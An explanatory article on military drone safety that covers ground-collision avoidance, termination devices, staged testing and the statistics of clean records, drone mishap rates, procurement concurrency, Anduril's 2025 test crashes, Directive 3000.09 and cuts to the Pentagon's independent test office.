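According to DefenceTalk, 24 people died in 34 Air Force accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 under control flew into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both figures are several years old, so the total is probably higher now. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and has an interest in a high count. The system is designed to act later than an alert pilot would, so it is unlikely that many of these pilots were about to save themselves, but nobody can prove that a particular pilot would have crashed. Even the student in Arizona was waking up as the aircraft began to recover.

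### The nuisance problem

That late timing was deliberate. The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that an activation is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. The drone in the earlier example would scrape the ground if it began its recovery at 120 metres. Switching at 176 metres leaves 0.9 seconds before that point, so the activation would not be a nuisance.

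The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying or turn the system off. Before it entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A drone has no pilot aboard to be disturbed by early recoveries, so its designers could accept them. But a needless climb may expose a reconnaissance drone to enemy radar, and its crew may then switch the monitor off for the next flight. The Watchkeeper crews used master override for much the same reason. A false recovery may also be more dangerous on a drone, since nobody on board can see that the ground is far away and interrupt it.

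Air forces evidently consider the system worth buying. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of carrier jet. On 2 December 2026 Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported an Israeli contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over an F-16 about to crash, even if its pilot has lost consciousness. These aircraft carry people, however, and the cost may not be justified for a drone, which has no pilot to save.

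### Is an expendable drone worth protecting?

Many drones exist because commanders can accept losing them. Merlin lists the removal of redundant systems as one reason NASA's research drones were cheap. The scale-model F-15s of the 1970s cost just over $250,000 each, compared with $6.8 million for the real fighter. Their weight limit left no room for duplicate systems, so a parachute was the only backup.

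This choice often makes financial sense. Suppose that a $100,000 drone crashes from a fault on 1% of its flights, and that a $20,000 backup would prevent nine out of ten of these crashes. If the enemy will probably shoot the drone down after ten flights anyway, the backup reduces the chance of losing it to a fault from 9.6% to 1.0%. That reduction is worth about $8,600, less than half the backup's price. Over 50 flights, the backup would save about $35,000, so it would be worth buying.

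But this calculation includes only the loss of the drone. In the failed mid-air catch of July 1974, an F-15 model's open parachute dragged on the helicopter and its crew until the line broke. The target drone that hit USS *Chancellorsville* was also expendable, but repairing the ship cost $30 million. Leaving out a safety device saves money for the owner, not for the people at risk in such accidents. Whatever the drone's price, their risk depends on its weight, speed and route.

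The Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria exclude small drones that fly under civil rules and are not intended for expendable targets, although a separate standard may apply when a range uses targets in live firing. Britain's military rule *RA2320 Issue 5* also covers people in the air, and lists immediate termination among the ways to keep a drone clear of other aircraft. A European draft standard for civil drones, which iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* summarises, sets tests for termination systems and covers features that soften the impact.

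A cheap drone does not need a duplicate flight computer, because it does not have to survive a fault. It should still come down where it will hurt nobody, and a timer or a fuel valve can often achieve that for far less money than a second computer. In war, however, an enemy can imitate the signal that triggers a termination receiver, or jam the radio link and easily bring down a drone whose timer cuts the engine after a minute of silence. An air force may reasonably disable both devices over the front line, provided that the crew can switch them on again before the drone flies home over friendly towns.

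## How drones are tested, and what tests can show

Testing is supposed to catch most faults before safety monitors and termination devices have to deal with them. Engineers usually test a new drone in stages, starting with calculations and ending with trials by ordinary crews, because a fault does much less harm if it is found on paper than if it first appears in flight over a town.

### From calculation to ordinary crews

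The first stage is analysis, in which engineers calculate the loads on the wing, choose the autopilot's gains, and list what would happen if each part failed. This can reveal weak structures and single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone would cause the loss of the aircraft. It cannot reveal a mistake in the equations or the effects of a part that nobody listed.

Next, the engineers put the equations into a simulator and fly the simulated drone thousands of times, varying the wind, the weight and the failures. Simulation is the best stage for finding bad combinations of reasonable rules, such as Watchkeeper's landing logic in cloud with the aborts switched off. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in, so engineers must check it against real flights. Bill Dana, a NASA research pilot, flew the three-eighths-scale F-15 from the ground in December 1973. Merlin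 reports that Dana found the aircraft a little harder to control than the simulator, although engineers had already sped the simulator up to 1.4 times real time to make it more realistic.

In the third stage, engineers connect the drone's real flight computer, and often the motors that move its control surfaces, to the simulator. The computer receives artificial sensor signals and responds as if it were flying. This test catches faults in wiring, timing and arithmetic that a simulation on an office computer can miss. It would have exposed the D-21's crude trigonometry, and a similar test with vibrated accelerometers would have exposed DAST's halved gain. It misses faults in how the sensors respond to the outside world. For example, it can't reveal that cloud reflects a laser altimeter's beam, because the computer is given an artificial height.

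The drone may then fly attached to a larger aircraft, or with a pilot aboard. Captive flight exposes the equipment to cold, vibration and radio interference, but does not test release, which is when the second Ryan 147J struck its carrier aircraft. A safety pilot can save the drone, but may also correct a small fault without noticing it.

Drones sometimes replace pilots in dangerous tests. According to Merlin, accidents destroyed more than two dozen piloted research aircraft and prototypes between 1943 and 1959, and more than half of the accidents were fatal. NASA therefore studied how the F-15 behaved in spins by dropping an unpowered scale model of the aircraft from a B-52 at about 45,000 feet. The results encouraged officials to go ahead with piloted spin trials.

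Test teams then widen the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres they allow the aircraft. They start with gentle flights and compare the measurements with the predictions after each step. If a wing's damping is 6% at Mach 0.70 and 4% at Mach 0.75, a straight line reaches zero at Mach 0.85, so the team might allow Mach 0.78 next, but not 0.85. This method catches faults that grow gradually, but works badly when the damping drops suddenly, as it may have done on DAST, because the team then needs a correct model to know how large a step is safe.

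Finally, ordinary crews operate the drone in realistic conditions, preferably against people who are trying to defeat it. They find confusing screens, checklists they don't have time to complete and spare parts that do not arrive. Engineers rarely find such problems, because they already know what the screen is supposed to mean. These trials are usually too short to reveal rare faults.

Passing every stage shows that a design can work, but each aircraft still has to be assembled correctly before each flight. A NASA committee had examined the F-15 model's parachute system with particular care, and the model had flown eight times before the mid-air catch failed in July 1974. The release mechanism had been assembled incorrectly. A faulty microswitch had also disabled the circuit for an explosive bolt that should have released the parachute when the model hit the ground, so the wind dragged the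 model nearly a quarter of a mile across the desert.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a drone has the same small chance λ of crashing in every hour of flight. The probability that it flies n hours without a crash is

e^(−λn).

To find the highest crash rate that a clean record leaves believable, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a drone flies n hours in testing without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about 3/n per hour. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of flying that long without a crash would have been less than 5%. After 300 hours without a crash, the drone might still crash as often as once every 100 hours.

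Showing a rate of fewer than one loss per 100,000 flight hours therefore takes about 300,000 flight hours without a loss. Ten drones that each flew 1,000 hours a year would need 30 years. One loss during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. No team can test a prototype for that long, so a claim that a new drone is this reliable has to rely on analysis and on experience with similar aircraft.

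The same rule applies to flights. The encrypted termination link flew about 40 times without a failure, but that record would be unsurprising even if the link failed once in 14 flights. The American rule for launch vehicles requires a reliability of 0.999, and the ranges would have needed about 3,000 flights without a failure to demonstrate it.

When some flights have failed, the failure rate also has a lower bound. The Army's SD-5 failed on four of 19 flights, or 21%. A true failure rate of 6% would give only about a 2.5% chance of four or more failures, and a rate of 46% would give only about a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. Any rate between these two fits the record reasonably well. If the SD-5's two partial successes are counted as failures, the range becomes 13% to 57%.

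The YFQ-42A's new autopilot had made about 43 flights by the summer of 2026. If the April crash was the only one caused by the autopilot, its true crash rate could be anywhere from one in 1,700 flights to one in eight. The crash proved that the autopilot had a serious fault, but it is very little help in estimating how often the repaired version will crash.

### Different conditions and new software

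These bounds assume that future flights will resemble the test flights. Suppose that a drone's software fails only when it lands through low cloud with one particular alarm switched off, and that this combination occurs on one landing in 500. The chance that 300 ordinary landings will never include it is 55%. A team that tests the combination finds the fault on the first attempt. Well-chosen tests can therefore reveal more than many more routine flights, although they do not give a failure rate.

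A simulator can run far more landings than flight tests can. A million simulated landings without a crash would put the upper bound on the crash rate at three per million, but only for the simulated drone, and they would not reduce the chance that the simulator is wrong.

Changing the software also weakens the evidence from earlier flights. Suppose a drone has flown 30,000 hours without a loss, and its engineers then rewrite the landing program. Those hours are still good evidence about the engine and the wings, but the new landing program has not flown. The engineers also have to show that the change does not affect anything else, which is difficult when programs share data and processor time.

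Even a small risk of introducing a fault adds up over many updates. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that crashes the drone once in 100 flights, each update adds an average of one crash per 5,000 flights. After 20 updates, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them introduced such a fault. Engineers therefore repeat the old tests after every change, a practice called regression testing. This shows whether the change has broken something that used to work, if one of the tests covers it.

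Trained software makes the problem worse, because retraining may change all of a network's internal numbers at once, leaving no unchanged part that the old evidence clearly applies to.

### How often the fleets crash

Only drones in regular service fly enough hours to give reliable loss rates. The US military usually counts Class A mishaps, which are accidents that destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost more than a set amount. The table's 2011 figure comes from the US Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, and its 2016 and 2023 figures come from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

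| Fiscal years | Aircraft | Event counted | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Predator | Aircraft lost | 14.2 |
| 2011 | All Air Force drones | Class A mishaps | 3.83 |
| 2016 | All Air Force drones | Class A mishaps | 3.58 |
| 2023 | All Air Force drones | Class A mishaps | 2.91 |
| 2023 | Crewed Air Force aircraft | Class A mishaps | 1.18 |

By comparison, DASH's rate of one loss per 60 hours in February 1968 comes to about 1,700 per 100,000.

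The improvement after 2005 is real. The later figures are much lower than the Predator figure, even though they include expensive damage and the Predator figure counts only lost aircraft. The cost threshold rose from $1 million to $2 million in fiscal 2010, which removed some minor accidents from the count, but a destroyed aircraft counts whatever its price.

The later changes are less certain. The Air Force had 13 Class A drone mishaps in 2011, which implies about 340,000 flight hours at that year's rate. A true rate anywhere from 2.0 to 6.5 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours could have produced 13 by chance, so the 2023 rate is compatible with no improvement since 2011. The 2023 rate was also the highest since 2016.

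Greg Grigson, an Air Force analyst, attributed the earlier fall to pilot training and design changes. Grigson also said that the Reaper and the Global Hawk, which have redundant systems, had lower cumulative rates than the F-16 fighter at that time. Redundancy probably helped, but these aircraft also came later and benefited from what crews had learned on the Predator. The Global Hawk's rate is particularly hard to interpret because the fleet is small. If it flew 20,000 hours in a year, one accident would make that year's rate 5, and no accidents would make it zero.

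Rates per hour also make aircraft that stay up for a long time look safer. If drone flights lasted 19 hours on average, the 2023 rate would mean one serious accident in about 1,800 flights. If crewed flights lasted two hours, their rate would mean one in about 42,000. The drones' accident rate is two and a half times the crewed rate per hour, but on these assumptions it would be more than twenty times as high per flight. The hourly rate is a fairer measure for faults that can occur at any time, while the rate per flight is fairer for accidents during take-off and landing.

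Many Reaper losses have ordinary mechanical causes. On 31 August 2025 a Reaper over the Middle East lost power near the end of a 19-hour mission. Its crew in South Dakota twice tried to restart the engine, glided the drone for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing, after which American forces destroyed the wreck. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that a wire, perhaps damaged by rubbing against something, had probably shut down the fuel system. This was the drone's first mission after a scheduled engine change. Maintenance, like a software update, can undermine earlier evidence about how a drone will behave.

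Another Reaper fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* describes a ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure" that was due for replacement after about 1,500 flight hours and may have worn out early. A short test programme would probably miss such a fault, because the part lasts for hundreds of hours. The magazine also reports that the Air Force lost an average of nearly 4.6 Reapers a year between fiscal 2015 and 2021, and that at least 12 more drones had mishaps after October 2022. Enemy fire has destroyed others, so a loss count can differ from an accident rate.

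### Buying before the tests are finished

If full confidence takes decades, no air force can wait for it. The argument over concurrency, the practice of ordering production before development and testing are finished, is about how much evidence a buyer should have before ordering.

In July 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which the president and the defense secretary had appointed to study the Pentagon, recommended "a general rule against concurrent development and production". It wanted the production decision to wait until prototypes had worked. GAO quotes this recommendation in its report on the AN/SQS-26, the sonar that was supposed to find targets for DASH. The Navy ordered the first two sonars for service use in May 1960, before it had received either experimental model. By the time it approved the sonar in November 1968, it had ordered 87 units of four models, two of which had already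 undergone major modification. The estimated development cost had grown from $12 million to $101 million.

The Navy replied that it had had no reasonable alternative and that the latest model was meeting its goals. GAO answered that installing an existing sonar in the new ships appeared feasible and would have been better, judging by the fleet's experience. In 1969 GAO had suggested that Congress might require the defense secretary either to confirm that all significant components had passed their tests or to explain why production could not wait, which stopped short of an absolute ban.

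The DASH case supports the panel's view more strongly than the sonar case does, since the Navy authorised DASH's production before any version had flown unmanned. But neither case proves that waiting is always better. A five-year delay also has disadvantages, and an audit of weapons introduced too early does not count them.

The Air Force now defends a faster approach. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone-wingman programme was set up so that the service could learn, even from "failing forward". He said in a statement to Defense One that the service would "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The results so far partly support him. The crash hurt nobody, investigators found a cause within weeks, and the competing YFQ-44A kept flying.

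The panel of 1970 would not have objected to crashing prototypes in order to learn from them, but buying aircraft before the tests are over moves risk from testing into service, because crews receive aircraft whose faults are still unknown. The drone that crashed was already what Defense One calls "production-representative", and the Air Force had asked for nearly $1 billion to buy its first wingmen. It awarded production contracts in June 2026, but the YFQ-42A did not fire its first air-to-air missile until November. If that test had revealed a faulty weapons bay, the Air Force would already have had aircraft on order with the same fault.

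How much this matters depends mainly on the cost of repairs. Suppose an air force builds 50 drones early, and there is an even chance that testing then reveals a fault in all of them. If each needs $2 million of new parts, the expected cost is $50 million. If each needs only a software update that costs $20,000 to install, the expected cost is $500,000. Early production therefore looks much more reasonable for the YFQ-42A, which needed new software, than for DASH, which needed a new height sensor and, later, better transistors. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a fault first appears in combat or over a town.

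GAO's advice has also changed. In a more recent report on weapon testing, GAO recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (computer models that engineers keep matched to the real product) and continuing to ask users for their views. These practices are quite close to what the Air Force says it is doing. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the report's 13 recommendations and rejected one. The remaining dispute is over whether independent testers see the failures, and whether they see them before the buyer has committed to the purchase.

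### Anduril's failed tests in 2025

Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, presents frequent failure as a strength. In November 2025 a military aircraft released one of its Altius drones over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether the drone could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. These details come from an Air Force test summary that Reuters obtained, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

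The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) appeared the same week, and The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises its findings. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed to follow instructions and automatically went idle. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's drone fighter before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

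Some of these incidents are more serious than others. The boats' designers may have intended them to go idle after a fault, since a boat, unlike an aeroplane, can stop. But the fact that so many stopped together suggests a common cause, and drifting boats can endanger other vessels. Finding engine damage before a flight is a success for ground testing. The fire is harder to excuse, because the range and the company could have expected an interceptor to crash eventually.

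Anduril replied, "We do fail … a lot". Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company as saying that it carries out thousands of tests a year and that it had corrected the Altius and flown it again two days later. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, blamed the bad publicity on resentful competitors. "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry," he told Semafor in *Anduril CEO*. Even if he is right about the competitors, the account of the Altius crashes comes from the Air Force's own summary.

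The general argument is sound, because a company that never loses a prototype is probably testing too gently, and thousands of tests will produce a long list of failures even at a low failure rate. But it applies best to prototypes, and by 2025 Anduril had already sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 of the company's drones that year. The Eglin tests may have involved a new version or a new launch method, which would make the crashes less worrying for existing customers.

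Anduril called the two crashes isolated and pointed to 2,000 flight hours. If these were the only losses in that time, the observed rate would be one per 1,000 hours, but with so few losses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 280 hours to one per 8,300. Anduril has not published its total number of failed flights, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

A developer can imitate a known jammer on a test range, but a real opponent changes the jamming once it stops working, so the last stage of testing has to take place in the field. Ukrainian soldiers complained that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance helicopter performed badly when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation. In January 2025, a Ghost X also fell out of control during US Army training near Hohenfels, Germany.

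### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense requires this kind of realistic testing for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, then realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who is taking countermeasures, and that it keeps its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input.

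Most new autonomous weapons also need two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before the weapon is fielded. The second review does not rule out concurrency, because a military service could in principle order aircraft before it takes place.

The directive also requires the services to test software changes made after the first operational trials, and to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing. A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. Somebody still has to decide whether a retrained network is substantially different. A team that updates an AI pilot within hours could not put every update through a full review, but if none were reviewed, the first approval would be meaningless because the software in use would no longer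 be what the officials had approved.

The directive has large exceptions. It does not cover unarmed drones, so it would not have applied to an aircraft like Watchkeeper. Semi-autonomous weapons must be tested but do not need the senior reviews, and neither do some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming objects. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate, though it requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. "Sufficient confidence" therefore remains a matter of judgement. That is understandable, because a statistical proof would take so many hours, but it makes the independence of the people judging very important.

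The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for trained software.

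Congress may put some of these requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, specify criteria for tests, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

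### A smaller test office

The directive gives much of the judging to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent Pentagon office that oversees realistic trials. According to CBS News, no weapon can legally go into full production without this office's approval. That wording leaves room for early production, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that General Atomics had built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production before the crash.

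In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In the order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he called some of the office's functions "redundant" and "nonessential" and said they made it harder to get good weapons into service quickly. Former officials replied that the Pentagon would lose its independent check.

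GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results of the cuts. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites its main figures: authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. CBS News gives the earlier number of civilians as 118, perhaps because some authorised posts were vacant. The office had about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and almost six afterwards. It also has military staff and outside analysts, so these ratios overstate each person's workload, but the increase is clear.

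GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining officers had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. By contrast, DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its evaluations as timely, rigorous and independent. That description could be accurate for the programmes the office still examines closely, even if GAO is right about the cuts.

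The gap is widest for weapons on the Pentagon's fast track, which skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them. GAO found that several factors, not only staff cuts, had shortened the list. It has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, since a contractor currently keeps this data.
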